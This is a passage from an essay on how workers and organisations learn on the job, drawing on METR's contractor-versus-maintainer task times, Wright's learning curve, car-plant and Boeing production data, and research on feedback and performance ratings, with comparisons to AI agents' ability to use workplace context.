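| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min | 5.7 |
| Half of the two-part issue (contractor had a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 64 min | 14 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min | 19 |

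Kwa and colleagues summarise this as contractors taking 5 to 18 times longer. The ratio for the statistical procedure is probably too low, because the contractor's solution still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it.

The gap may be better expressed as a fixed amount of extra time than as a multiple. The extra time varies much less than the ratio. Every contractor needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainer, perhaps because each had to spend a similar amount of time learning how the project worked. One of the tasks without a contractor time took a maintainer 235 minutes. A newcomer would need a little over five hours for it if the extra time were fixed at 80 minutes, but 20 to 70 hours if newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long. Four short tasks are not enough evidence to tell which estimate is closer.

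The gap mixes familiarity with the project, general knowledge and perhaps ability, because this study, unlike the surgeon study, did not hold the person constant. Some contractors had to look up general tools and methods, and one of the questions was "what is bootstrapping again?", about a standard statistical technique. The maintainers may also have been stronger programmers, as METR (2026) says top engineers would be faster than its contractors.

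Three AI models from 2024 also attempted the tasks. Contractors' times predicted fairly well which tasks the models could do, but maintainers' times did not. In about 30 attempts, none of the models added the comments to ten files, the job that took a maintainer five minutes. Kwa and colleagues thought the models and the contractors had trouble for different reasons, because the models had the knowledge of tools and techniques but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. Far more capable models have since replaced these three, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents, but it still matters which people the models are compared with.

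METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent is expected to complete half the time. The people who set those times generally started each task with little or no background. On the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelance contractor, not for someone who knows the project. If the ratios above held generally, a maintainer might do that task in 7 to 24 minutes. If newcomers instead took a fixed 80 minutes longer, the maintainer might do it in 40. An agent that matches newcomers has therefore matched employees in their first days, and most employees soon get much faster.

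### What an AI system could read

How much of the missing knowledge an agent could get by reading depends on what the workplace has recorded. In a comment on the METR paper, Samuel Albanie uses the phrase "context overhang" for information that is not yet in a model's context window but probably soon will be. The term best fits a company's documents, such as a claims office's plan booklets, code lists and memos, or a software project's code. An agent with permission to open these can read them far faster than a trainee, though it may not be able to tell which of two contradictory memos people still follow. Access isn't always enough, since the models in METR's test had the repository to work in and still failed at most of the tasks.

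Unwritten rules show up indirectly in the decisions people make. When METR's maintainers independently graded solutions to the issues, their scores correlated at 88 to 91%, against 50 to 60% for contractors. The maintainers evidently shared a sense of what was acceptable in that project, which the contractors could not get from the issue and the code alone. An agent might infer such standards from a long history of accepted and rejected changes, or from an insurer's record of voids, particularly where reviewers gave reasons. It could not infer a rule that has never come up, and people deliberately leave some rules unwritten, such as which official step everyone skips.

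Records of what individual people want are patchier. An agent that is allowed to see a manager's edits to earlier reports can learn a good deal about what the manager will want in the next one. In an operating theatre, there may be almost nothing to read. Huckman and Pisano cite research showing that well-practised surgical teams can often work with very little talk, so even a complete transcript would contain little of what the nurses know about the surgeon.

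When something broke and somebody had to repair it, the failure is usually well documented in bug reports and the saved history of the codebase. Attempts that people abandoned before they caused any damage are much harder to find, because few people write a report about an idea they gave up after an afternoon. The finished code contains only the ideas that were kept, so a new agent may propose an abandoned one again, as a new employee would until a longer-serving colleague remembered trying it. An agent's own failed attempts are easier to keep, since the program that runs it can log every step, but the log doesn't include anything people tried before the agent started.

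## How organisations learn apart from their workers

The typical production worker in Weiss's study stopped improving by the sixth month, but some factories keep becoming more efficient for years. The Horndal ironworks in Sweden made no new investment for 15 years, yet its output per hour of work rose by about 2% a year, or roughly a third in all (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012, *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*). The ironworkers are unlikely to have needed 15 years to learn their jobs, so some of the improvement was probably in how the works operated, and would have remained if a worker left.

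### Wright's rule

In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of aeroplanes against the number built. Each time the cumulative number doubled, the cost fell by about the same percentage. Engineers came to expect a fall of 20%, and called the result an 80% curve. If the first plane takes 100 hours of labour, the second takes 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51. In general, the nth plane takes

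y(n) = a·n^b

hours, where a is the time for the first plane and b is the logarithm of 0.8 to base 2, or about −0.32.

Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, explains the rule in this way, plane by plane. Wright's own version concerned the average cost of all the planes built so far, as GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's guide to estimating costs, points out. The two versions give quite different answers:

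| Plane | Hours, if each plane follows the 80% curve | Hours, if the running average follows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 80 | 60 |
| 4th | 64 | 45 |
| 8th | 51 | 35 |

The first eight planes take about 535 hours under one version of the curve and 410 under the other. Defence cost analysts still routinely use these curves (Ahern and Ritschel, 2025), so mixing up the versions could be expensive.

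The formula sets no lower limit on the time a plane takes, so it implies that the thousandth takes 11 hours and the millionth about one. The Boston Consulting Group, which built its business on the "experience curve" in the 1960s, asserted that costs fall by 20 to 30% with every doubling "without limit". Thompson (2012) quotes this claim in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* and argues that there is too little direct evidence to treat the curve as organisational learning at all.

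Wright avoided calling it a learning curve. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* quotes Wright's reasons for the falling cost of planes, which include workers becoming more proficient and facing fewer disconcerting changes. A longer production run also spreads machine setup time over more planes, which is an ordinary economy of scale. Finally, better tooling and standard procedures let a company use less-skilled labour. This last reason is nearly the opposite of the first, because planes get cheaper while workers need to know less.

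The economist Kenneth Arrow made learning by doing part of the theory of economic growth in 1962. He argued that firms become more productive by solving the problems that arise during production. But learning from repetition of the same problem has "sharply diminishing returns" (quoted in Clement, 2011, *Is forgetting a problem?*), so steady improvement requires new problems. Arrow therefore measured experience by cumulative investment, reasoning that new equipment changes the work. The Horndal ironworks does not fit this measure well, since it improved for 15 years without new investment.

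### A car plant and its second shift

Levitt and colleagues had much better records than Wright. They studied a large carmaker's assembly plant over one production year, during which the plant built about 190,000 cars. Its software recorded when each of several hundred operations took place on each car, along with any defects. The company had just redesigned the car, rearranged the line and moved to teams whose members rotated through a set of related tasks, so everyone started more or less afresh. The equipment and layout then stayed essentially fixed for the year.

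In mid-August the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the production year about 10. A tenfold rise in cumulative output halved the defect rate, a fall of 19% per doubling. This is close to the 20% fall in hours per doubling on Wright's 80% curve.

Levitt and colleagues checked whether recorded defects had fallen only because workers had become less diligent about recording them. They used the plant's separate quality audits, in which inspectors examined 15 to 20 finished cars a day. Audit scores improved by about 70% in the first eight to ten weeks, and the most serious faults declined fastest. Each defect also added about 48 cents to a car's early warranty claims, so the fall in defects over the year saved about $5.4 million.

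Seven weeks after the first shift began, the plant added a second shift of new workers whose only training was a week of watching the first shift at their stations. The newcomers started with a defect rate slightly below the first shift's current rate and averaged 5 to 10% fewer defects over the year. If the first shift's improvement had come mainly from personal skill, the newcomers should have started with a much higher rate. The stations that caused the most trouble on one shift also tended to cause the most on the other, although different people worked at them.

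Levitt and colleagues conclude that much of the learning was in the plant's equipment and organisation, not in individual workers. They suggest that some of it could have got there through the whiteboards where each team wrote down its problems. About every two weeks, managers came round and fixed what they could at reasonable cost. Once a manager had moved an awkwardly placed tool, for example, nobody on either shift had to learn to work around it.

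The newcomers could have picked up some of this by watching. Levitt and colleagues reply that the first shift had taken much longer than a week to build its knowledge, and that even a perfect handover would have made the second shift only as good as the first. I accept this argument only up to a point, because the managers and engineers who had dealt with the first seven weeks' problems were presumably still around. The second shift is strong evidence that the learning could survive a change of line workers, but it does not show what would have happened if everybody had left.

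The plant's absence records support the same conclusion, though less strongly. A large rise in absences (one standard deviation) went with only a small rise in defects (a seventh of a standard deviation). But team members rotated through each other's tasks and could cover for a missing colleague, so the line lost little knowledge when someone was away for a day.

New models caused much more trouble than new workers did. Seventeen weeks into the year, the plant began building a second model on the same platform. Its defect rate started high and took four weeks to fall to the first model's. A third model, introduced 13 weeks later, still had about 16 defects per car over the last 12 weeks of the year, compared with 8 for the other two. While the plant was increasing production of the third model, defects on the first, the one most similar to it, rose by almost 30%. Evidently, much of the knowledge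 the plant had accumulated was specific to one model.

### Where the learning is kept

Organisational learning researcher Linda Argote and her colleagues say an organisation can hold knowledge in its people, its tools and layout, its routines (the usual sequence of tasks and the rules for doing them), and the connections among these, including who is good at what and whom to ask. The car plant's whiteboards moved knowledge out of people and into tools and routines. The claims trainees Wenger studied lost knowledge held in connections when they left their classmates for a new unit, even though they still had all the manuals.

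Boeing's wartime factory in Seattle shows how far tools and routines can make up for inexperienced workers. A B-17 bomber took about 142,800 hours of direct labour in September 1941 and about 15,300 in August 1944, a fall of 89%. Meanwhile the workforce became less skilled, as Mishina shows from an air force report written just after the war. Experienced craftsmen enlisted or became supervisors, and the company hired whoever it could find. The number of women it employed rose from fewer than 1,000 in 1941 to 16,000 by early 1944, so many of the people building planes when the factory was most efficient had worked in a factory for only a year or two.

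Mishina attributes most of the improvement to how work moved through the factory. Templates and illustrated instructions reduced errors in making parts, so assembly workers spent less time reworking ones that did not fit. Boeing also divided the plane into more and smaller subassemblies, which let more people work on it at once without getting in each other's way. The average time a plane spent in the factory fell from about a month and a half in late 1942 to half a month in 1944.

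The 89% figure somewhat overstates the factory's improvement, because it counts only direct labour. Boeing's production planning and control staff grew from 200 in 1939 to almost 3,000 in early 1945, though some of those worked on a newer bomber, and the purchasing group that tracked outside parts grew from six people to 130. Workers on the line needed to know less partly because more people elsewhere were organising their work.

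### Forgetting

An organisation can also lose what it has learned. Levitt and March (1988) (a different Levitt) write that organisations record their lessons in a collective memory that is "sometimes jumbled" and sometimes lost. The best-known measurement is in Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting*, which uses Lockheed's labour records for the L-1011, an airliner. The company built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984. By the 112th plane, the hours required had fallen to about a sixth of those for the first. They then rose again, contrary to Wright's rule, under which the hours keep falling as more planes are built.

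Benkard's explanation is that experience wears off. In the model, a firm's stock of experience E changes each month according to

E(t) = δ·E(t−1) + q(t−1)

where q is the number of planes built in a month and δ is the share of experience that lasts from one month to the next. Benkard estimated δ at 0.96, so about 61% of the stock survives a year. If a firm builds planes at a steady rate, its stock levels off at 25 months' worth of production, and the hours per plane stop falling. If it then halves its rate for long enough, the stock halves too, and on Benkard's estimates each plane eventually takes about 55% more labour.

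Lockheed's output swung widely, from 4 planes a year to 42. The company laid people off in slumps and often could not get the same people back. A union agreement also gave senior workers first claim on vacancies, so filling one job could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. When Lockheed brought out a shorter version of the plane, Benkard estimates that only about 70% of experience carried over to it.

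Benkard thinks that learning in aircraft production comes mainly from workers becoming more experienced, which is hard to reconcile with Mishina's account of Boeing. The two accounts may differ because the work differed. At its peak Boeing delivered 362 nearly identical bombers in a month, which made it practical to break the job into pieces that a newcomer could do. An L-1011 assembly could take a worker up to four weeks, and airlines wanted each plane customised, so there was less to gain from turning everything into a routine.

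Other researchers doubt that Lockheed forgot very much. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that simpler explanations do at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas, a rival manufacturer, and had detailed cost data on its MD-80. Clement reports that the three attributed that plane's rising costs to parts shortages, strikes and airlines taking parts from unfinished planes to repair grounded ones. Forgetting also explained less of the L-1011's costs once they added strikes and an indirect measure of parts shortages to the analysis. They also found that costs returned to normal soon after strikes, but this is a weak test of forgetting, since the same workers generally come back and managers had kept the line going.

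Estimates of forgetting in other industries vary so much that they may be measuring different things. A study of wartime shipyards by Argote, Beckman and Epple implied that only 3.2% of the stock of knowledge survived a year, and staff turnover explained little of the loss. Mishina reasonably asks who could have held this knowledge and forgotten it so fast. At the car plant, allowing for forgetting barely improved the fit of the learning curve. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, followed both ambulance companies and their individual staff, a more promising approach because it separates the effect of people leaving from the decay of skills among those who stayed. They found that the companies did forget, and that decaying skills were a sizeable part of the reason.

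### The same operation at 16 hospitals

If experience alone set the pace, organisations that started the same task with the same training would improve at similar rates. Gary Pisano, Richard Bohmer and Amy Edmondson tested this in *Organizational Differences in Rates of Learning*, using the operating times of 660 patients at 16 hospitals adopting a new, minimally invasive form of heart surgery. All the teams had a good reputation and had attended the same three-day course. The operation gave nurses and other staff larger roles than conventional surgery did. In *Learning new technical and interpersonal routines in operating room teams*, Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano (2000) found from 165 interviews that the teams therefore had to relearn how to work together.

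Operations generally got faster with experience, but at significantly different rates across hospitals. One community hospital was slower than average for its first seven cases. By its 50th, its estimated time for a comparable operation was 132 minutes, against an average of 220, according to *Teamwork Characterizes Surgical Teams That Are Faster Learners of New Procedures* (2001), a summary from INFORMS, the society that published the study. At the 40th case, estimates ranged from 143 minutes at this hospital to 305 at the slowest. Hospitals averaged only about 41 patients each, so some of these figures are projections from a fitted curve.

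At the fast hospital, the surgeon chose people who had already worked well together, and the same team that had attended the course did the first 15 cases. Staff from the departments involved began talking to each other before the first operation. A famous academic medical centre was one of the slowest learners. It picked its team mainly by who was available, and only three of the four people who had trained together were present for the first case. The team held no meetings before operations, and the surgeon told the researchers, "I try to do something new on every case."

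These data show clearly that results varied between hospitals, but the explanation is less certain. The researchers compared hospitals whose results had already turned out well or badly, and a surgeon who assembles a good team may also be better in other ways. The members of the fast team also knew each other better at the start, which a count of operations leaves out. And a shorter operation is good for patients only if the surgery is equally good.

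### Does producing more cause the improvement?

Governments have often treated Wright's rule as causal and supported young industries so that growing output would lower their costs, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer observe. This policy works only if producing more causes costs to fall, and a close fit to the curve is poor evidence that it does. Suppose a firm's cumulative output doubles every year, while its costs fall by 20% a year because its suppliers keep improving. Its costs will fit an 80% curve perfectly even if the firm has learned nothing from production.

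Levitt and colleagues checked for this at the car plant by adding a time trend to their analysis. Cumulative output still predicted fewer defects, while the passage of time by itself was associated with slightly more defects. New equipment is also an unlikely explanation, because the plant had installed it before the year began. At Boeing, 96% of the wartime investment in the plant was in place by the end of 1942, before much of the fall in labour hours.

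Scale is harder to rule out, because Boeing's monthly output rose along with its cumulative output, and large-scale production can be cheaper even if nobody learns anything. Mishina argues that greater efficiency mostly caused the higher monthly output, rather than the reverse. The number of direct workers stayed at about 17,000 from 1942, so the factory could deliver many more planes a month only by using fewer hours on each. In Mishina's statistical analysis, the best predictor of efficiency, after allowing for the current rate of output, was the highest monthly output the factory had yet achieved, and adding cumulative output did not improve the prediction. This resembles Arrow's point about new problems, since the factory seems to have improved when it had to do something it had never done before. However, the analysis uses only 40 months of data from one factory.

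Falling costs can also raise output, because a cheaper product sells better. This was hardly a problem for the B-17, which Boeing sold only to the government in wartime. At the car plant, managers might have sped up the line when defects were low. Levitt and colleagues tried to deal with this by using each shift's output to predict the other's, and got similar results. This check would detect managers moving work to whichever shift was doing better, but not managers speeding up both. They also note that managers may have run the line slowly at first to leave time for fixing problems. Output would then have grown because the plant had learned, and the close relationship between output and defects would be partly incidental.

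Together with the hospital evidence, this suggests that production gives an organisation chances to learn, which it may not use. A manager who doubled output but ignored the whiteboards would have little reason to expect 19% fewer defects.

### Fixed weights in a better workplace

An AI model with fixed weights is in a similar position to the car plant's second shift. An insurer could improve such a model's claims work without changing the model, by correcting its instructions, giving it a better search tool or adding a check for missing referrals. Every new session would start with these improvements, including any the agent had saved in persistent memory. The second shift and the B-17 are evidence that such gains can be large, at least where the work is repetitive and someone can divide it into standard steps.

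In both factories, though, people had to find out what was wrong. Car workers noticed when a task was going badly and wrote it on the board, and managers decided which complaints to act on. Boeing employed thousands of planners. If an agent works around a confusing claim form in every session without reporting it, its supervisor won't know the form needs fixing. Even a well-run office would have to repeat much of this work when the insurer introduced a new plan, as the car plant did with each new model.

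## What feedback at work consists of

The whiteboards at the car plant were useful because someone had already noticed that a task was going badly. Individual workers find out about problems from several sources, and most people wouldn't call much of this information feedback. The amount they get matters for the comparison with AI. Researchers who train models call feedback *sparse* when it comes rarely, for example when a model learns only at the end of a long task whether it succeeded. Human feedback would seem even sparser if we counted only annual appraisals.

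### One report and what comes back

Suppose a junior analyst at an insurer spends a week on a report on why chiropractic claims cost more this year, with a forecast for next year. The details below are invented, but the mix of feedback is typical.

| What happens | Source | Delay | How often such things happen | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A total in the spreadsheet does not match the ledger | Results | Seconds | Many times a day | Verdict |
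| A colleague sees that a chart mixes two sets of plan codes, and rebuilds it | Colleague | Hours | A few times a week | Correction and demonstration |
| The manager moves the recommendation to the top and adds that the director reads only the first page | Manager | Two days | With most reports | Correction and reason |
| The finance department, which asked for the report, wants to know how much of the rise comes from one new clinic | Customer | A week | With some reports | A question that exposes a gap |
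| Costs turn out 8% above the forecast | Results | A year | Once a year | Verdict |
| The analyst gets 4 out of 5 in the annual appraisal | Manager | Up to a year | Once a year | Verdict |

The content of the feedback mostly determines what the analyst can do next. A verdict conveys only how good the work is. A correction shows what to change in this report. A reason helps with later reports too, because an analyst who knows the director's habits will put the recommendation on the first page every time. A demonstration by itself is a learning signal rather than feedback. The colleague's rebuilt chart is both, because the analyst can compare it with the original and see what was wrong.

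The quick signals tend to test narrow things. A spreadsheet can show that two totals disagree, but only the finance department can judge whether the report answers the question the department asked. The forecast is the best test of whether the analyst understood the claims. But by the time it fails, a clinic may have closed or a plan may have changed, and the analyst may not remember the assumptions behind it. The appraisal is also hard to learn from, because it sums up perhaps 40 reports in one number without showing which ones to imitate.

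Some feedback never reaches the analyst. If the manager fixes the chart before sending the report on, finance gets a better report, but the analyst doesn't learn that the chart needed fixing. If finance never mentions the report again, the analyst can't tell whether the report settled the matter or nobody read it.

### When feedback makes performance worse

Feedback helps on average. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effects, based on 23,663 observations, from studies that compared people who received feedback with people who did not. The average effect was 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer to about the 66th percentile of the group without feedback. If the result carried over to factory operatives, whose output has a standard deviation of about 14% of the average on Bishop's evidence, they would produce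 roughly 6% more.

But in more than a third of the cases, feedback lowered performance. Chance would explain only some of these results. If the true effect were always 0.41, about one in ten comparisons with 39 observations, roughly the average number, would come out below zero. Kluger and DeNisi also concluded that the failures could not be explained by sampling error or by whether the feedback was positive or negative.

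Their own explanation is that the effect of feedback depends on where it directs a person's attention. It can point to the details of the task, to the gap between the person's performance and the goal, or to the self. A manager might tell the analyst that the chart mixes two sets of plan codes, that the report falls short of what finance needs, or that the analyst is the weakest member of the team. The last comment is likely to leave the analyst worrying about the job or composing a defence instead of fixing the codes. Praise can draw attention to the self too. Across the studies, feedback became less effective as it moved attention away from the task and towards the self.

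Kluger and DeNisi called this theory preliminary and said the results also depended on features of the task that researchers still poorly understood. Most of the evidence for it comes from comparing experiments that differed in more than the kind of feedback. Still, it plausibly explains why the same manager's comments could help with one report and do harm with the next.

Later reviews also find that feedback improves performance on average, but that its effects vary widely. CEBMa, a centre that summarises research for managers, cites a much larger average effect of 0.73 from the education researcher John Hattie's synthesis of 23 meta-analyses, but stresses that effects differ greatly with circumstances. A 2005 meta-analysis by Smither, London and Reilly is closer to ordinary office life, since it covers schemes in which employees receive ratings from their bosses, colleagues and subordinates.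 TLNT's *Does Feedback Really Improve Performance*, an article for personnel managers, reports that the meta-analysis found nearly all the effects were positive, across 21 studies of 7,707 employees. But Smither, London and Reilly described the improvement as generally small, and they measured it by later ratings, which are a poor measure of how well somebody works.

### What a rating measures

If a rating mainly reflected the employee's work, different people who know that work would give similar ratings. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) tested this with two datasets covering 4,492 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers rated themselves on the same three. The ratings were meant to help the managers develop, so the raters had less reason to adjust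 their scores to influence someone's pay.

| Share of the variation in ratings due to | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| The individual rater's tendencies | 62% | 53% |
| The manager's performance | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

The small remainder came from the rater's position in the organisation. On these figures, a manager who wants to know why two scores differ should look first at who gave them.

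*Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) argues that people at the same level share a view of the manager, and that earlier analyses mistook this shared view for individual quirks. It cites a meta-analysis by Conway and Huffcutt in which ratings from the same group correlated at .40 on average, compared with .22 for ratings from different groups. In the paper's own analysis, the rater's position explained much more of the variation in ratings than Scullen and colleagues had found, and general performance explained much less. If this is right, a manager who gets high marks from the boss and low marks from subordinates may have received two accurate ratings, and an average of all the scores would hide both.

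Ratings agree better when they all come from supervisors. For a long time the standard estimate of the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same person was .52. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combines 132 samples and estimates it at .65, with .57 for managerial jobs and .68 for other jobs. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a correlation of .65 means that two supervisors will disagree 27% of the time about whether an employee is above or below average, compared with 33% at .52 and 50% if they tossed coins.

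Supervisors may disagree about an employee because they see different parts of the job. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, give the example of one supervisor who sees an employee dealing with clients and another who sees the same employee organising deliveries. In their two samples of supervisor ratings, differences related to the rater made up more than 49% of the variation and general performance more than 27%. Separate qualities such as teamwork accounted for only 1 to 11%. Nobody knows how much of the rater-related variation reflects real differences in the employee's work across parts of the job. Whatever the amount, the small share for separate qualities is a problem for the employee, because the detailed scores on an appraisal form mostly repeat the supervisor's overall impression.

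### What a manager adds

A poor rater can still be a good manager, and what managers contribute is easier to see in their workers' output. *The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2012) uses records from a large service company whose name and exact business are confidential. Its employees handled about ten customer transactions an hour on computers that timed them. The records cover 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses between June 2006 and May 2010. The bosses influenced workers mainly by teaching and motivating them, and generally did not hire people or assign tasks.

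Workers changed bosses three or four times a year, so Lazear and colleagues could compare the same person's speed under different bosses. They estimated that replacing a boss at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th would raise a nine-person team's output by about 12 transactions an hour, slightly more than adding a tenth worker would. To check whether good bosses had simply been given good workers, they looked at new hires, whom the company placed wherever there was a vacancy. Each boss's quality, estimated from experienced workers only, predicted the new hires' output fairly well.

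They also estimated how far a boss's help reached. If it worked like a lecture, every member of the team would get the full benefit, and a team of nine would gain nine times as much as one worker alone. If it worked like private tutoring, the team would have to share what one worker could have had. The estimate for the average team of 9.04 people was

9.04^(1 − 0.3) = 4.7

times the benefit to one worker, about halfway between the two.

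The paper's best-known figure, that the average boss is 1.75 times as productive as the average worker, deserves less confidence. The records show how bosses differ from each other, but little about how a team would perform without a boss. To calculate the figure, Lazear and colleagues therefore assumed that a boss at the 10th percentile is worth as much as a worker at the 90th.

For learning on the job, the most important part of a boss's effect is what remains after the boss has gone. About 35% of the difference that a particular boss made was still there after six months, and 26% after a year, which suggests that much of the advantage of a good boss lasts only while the boss is around. Lazear and colleagues had no evidence on whether the lasting part came from teaching and the rest from motivation. The 26% is also not the share of a boss's teaching that workers retain, because the method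 misses anything that all bosses teach equally well.

### Comments on code

Lazear and colleagues could measure what bosses achieved but not what they told their workers. Software companies have a written record of feedback because code review is usually compulsory. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) uses these records from an online retailer in the Fortune 500. Between August 2019 and December 2020, 1,055 engineers there received 174,014 comments, with an average of 6.5 comments per program (a self-contained change to the code) and 16 words per comment. The researchers had a sample of 5,377 comments judged by outside engineers, who found 76% helpful and 60% specific enough to act on, and thought 51% explained the reasoning behind them.

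Before the pandemic, some teams at the company's headquarters sat together in one building, and others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Engineers on the teams that sat together received 23.9% more comments on each program. Most of this gap disappeared when the offices closed in 2020 and everybody worked from home. Emanuel and colleagues conclude that losing proximity reduced comments by 18.3%, or about 1.5 per program. Harder projects probably don't explain the drop, because only comments from teammates fell, not those from colleagues who had never sat nearby.

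Engineers who sat with their teammates wrote more to each other, apparently because talking made it easier to ask. While the offices were open, they asked 48% more follow-up questions in their code reviews. A single distant teammate reduced this advantage. Many teams held a meeting online if even one member could not be there in person, and colleagues who still sat together exchanged 14.5% fewer comments when one teammate was in the other building.

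The engineers with the most to learn lost the most feedback. Recent hires on teams that had sat together lost 2.0 comments per program compared with similar engineers on split teams, and engineers under 29 lost 2.5. Women lost 3.7 and men 1.0, partly because women working at a distance asked fewer people for feedback. Proximity made no detectable difference for engineers who were neither young nor new to the company.

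More comments are only useful if the code gets better. Emanuel and colleagues could study this after 2022, when the company began calling people back to the office. Once it required three days a week, engineers whose teammates were all based at headquarters were 2.2 percentage points less likely than those on scattered teams to add files that somebody deleted within six months. They were also 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug. Both differences are substantial compared with the average rates of 15% and 3.5%. The gains were roughly twice as large for younger engineers and recent hires.

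Reviewers who catch more errors improve the code even if its author learns nothing. The better evidence of learning comes from the period when everyone was at home and received similar amounts of feedback. Engineers who had sat with their teammates before the closure still added fewer files that were later deleted, by 2.4 percentage points, and fewer serious bugs, by 3.1 percentage points. The longer they had sat together, the better their code was. The second difference is surprisingly large given an average bug rate of only 3.5%, and I would not rely on the exact figure. The comment records stop in December 2020, just when the quality records begin, so nobody could trace a particular comment to a later improvement. People who sit together also learn by watching and overhearing each other, and the study cannot separate this from the effect of the comments.

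Helping juniors progress took up senior engineers' time. The typical engineer at the company wrote about two programs a month for the main body of code. While the offices were open, seniors who sat with their teammates wrote 0.76 fewer a month than seniors on split teams. After the closure, their output rose by 0.58 programs a month relative to seniors on split teams. Under the three-day rule, engineers on teams based together again wrote fewer programs, by 11.7%, mainly because the experienced ones wrote less. When Emanuel and colleagues presented the results at the company, a senior engineer called them "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home, but had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

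The company also lost some of the benefit when engineers left. During the closure, 1.2% of engineers from teams that had sat together left for better jobs each month, compared with 0.9% of similar engineers from split teams. The difference was concentrated among young engineers, which fits the idea that much of the feedback they received built general skill.

### A rating and a correction, measured in bits

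A comment and an annual rating can be compared in bits, the standard measure of information. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The calculation that follows is a rough illustration with some invented numbers, and it does not come from a study.

A five-point rating carries at most

log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits

and only if all five grades are equally common. If 60% of employees get a 3, 20% a 4, 10% a 2, and 5% each of the extreme grades, the average falls to 1.7 bits.

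Some of this information is about the rater. Suppose that performance and ratings both follow a normal distribution, and let R be the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the employee's performance. A rating then carries

−½ log₂(1 − R)

bits about that performance. If R is 0.65, as the recent estimate of agreement between supervisors might suggest, this is about 0.8 bits. With the 25% in Scullen and colleagues' second data set, it is 0.2. Rounding to five grades can only reduce it further. Even on the generous figure, the analyst's appraisal provides less information about a year's performance than one honest answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question.

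Now suppose the manager writes, "The July total counts some claims twice because the plan codes changed; match on member number." This names the error, the cause and the remedy. If any of 200 figures in the report could have been wrong, with 16 equally likely causes and 8 equally likely remedies for each, the sentence carries

log₂ 200 + log₂ 16 + log₂ 8 = 7.6 + 4 + 3 = 14.6 bits

or about six times the maximum for the rating. With other invented numbers the answer would be different, but a correction does not need to contain much to beat a rating. At the online retailer, the average program changed seven files. A comment that only identified which of the seven had a fault could carry up to 2.8 bits.

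All of this assumes an analyst who had no idea what was wrong. How much information a correction contains depends on what the receiver already expects. An analyst who knew about the new codes but forgot them needs to hear only which total is wrong. A trainee in the first week may not know what a member number is or how to match on one, so the correction contains plenty of new information but doesn't help until somebody explains it. The correction is most valuable to someone who didn't know the codes had changed but knows enough to carry it out.

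The manager can be brief because the analyst already knows so much. The analyst understands "match on member number" because of years of schooling and several months of handling claims. Such prior knowledge lets people learn a great deal from one sentence, and it partly explains their sample efficiency at work.

Feedback that contains fewer bits can be more valuable. The warning "don't send this" may contain less information than a long comment on the colours in a chart, but it could save the company from publishing a serious error. A correction is also worth more if the same problem will come up again. The analyst will use the rule about member numbers in every report that covers July, whereas a misspelt name needs correcting only once.

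### Is feedback at work sparse?

At the online retailer, newcomers who wrote two programs a month and received 6.5 comments on each would get about 13 comments a month, or more than 150 a year. That count excludes error messages, failed tests, conversations and comments on code outside the main body. The claims trainees Wenger studied had a quality reviewer, so neither group had to wait for an annual appraisal to find out what they were doing wrong.

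Both employers required checking, however, and many do not. A survey of other jobs that asked how often the manager gives feedback would miss most of the feedback that someone like the analyst receives. An engineer who gets 150 comments a year from colleagues might truthfully answer "twice a year". A broader question would run into the same problem as surveys of informal learning, because few people would remember a spreadsheet total that fails to match as feedback, even though it is a useful signal.

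Formal evaluation is sparse and noisy, but corrections and visible consequences can be plentiful, at least for new employees whose work somebody checks. They are scarcer when colleagues are far away, and they help least in judging decisions whose results take years to appear. If the junior analyst is promoted to deciding which plans the insurer should offer, wrong totals will still show up in the spreadsheet within seconds. But it may take several years of claims to show whether a plan was a good idea, and by then the company's prices and customers will have changed.

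## Deliberate practice and the limits of experience

An insurance manager who has spent ten years choosing plans may have learned little about which ones work. Most workers see the results of their work much sooner than that manager does, but many still stop improving well below what they could achieve. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) describes typesetters with about ten years in the trade who improved their performance by 58 to 97% over 20 weeks when they could earn a bonus for it. Part of that gain presumably came from extra effort, but Safelite's experienced installers gained only 18% when they moved to piece rates, so the typesetters had probably also found better ways of working.

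### Practice aimed at a weakness

Deliberate practice targets a particular weakness through repetition with immediate feedback, usually under a teacher. A violin teacher might notice that a student rushes one passage and set an exercise for it. The student then repeats the exercise alone, listening for the fault each time, and plays the passage again at the next lesson.

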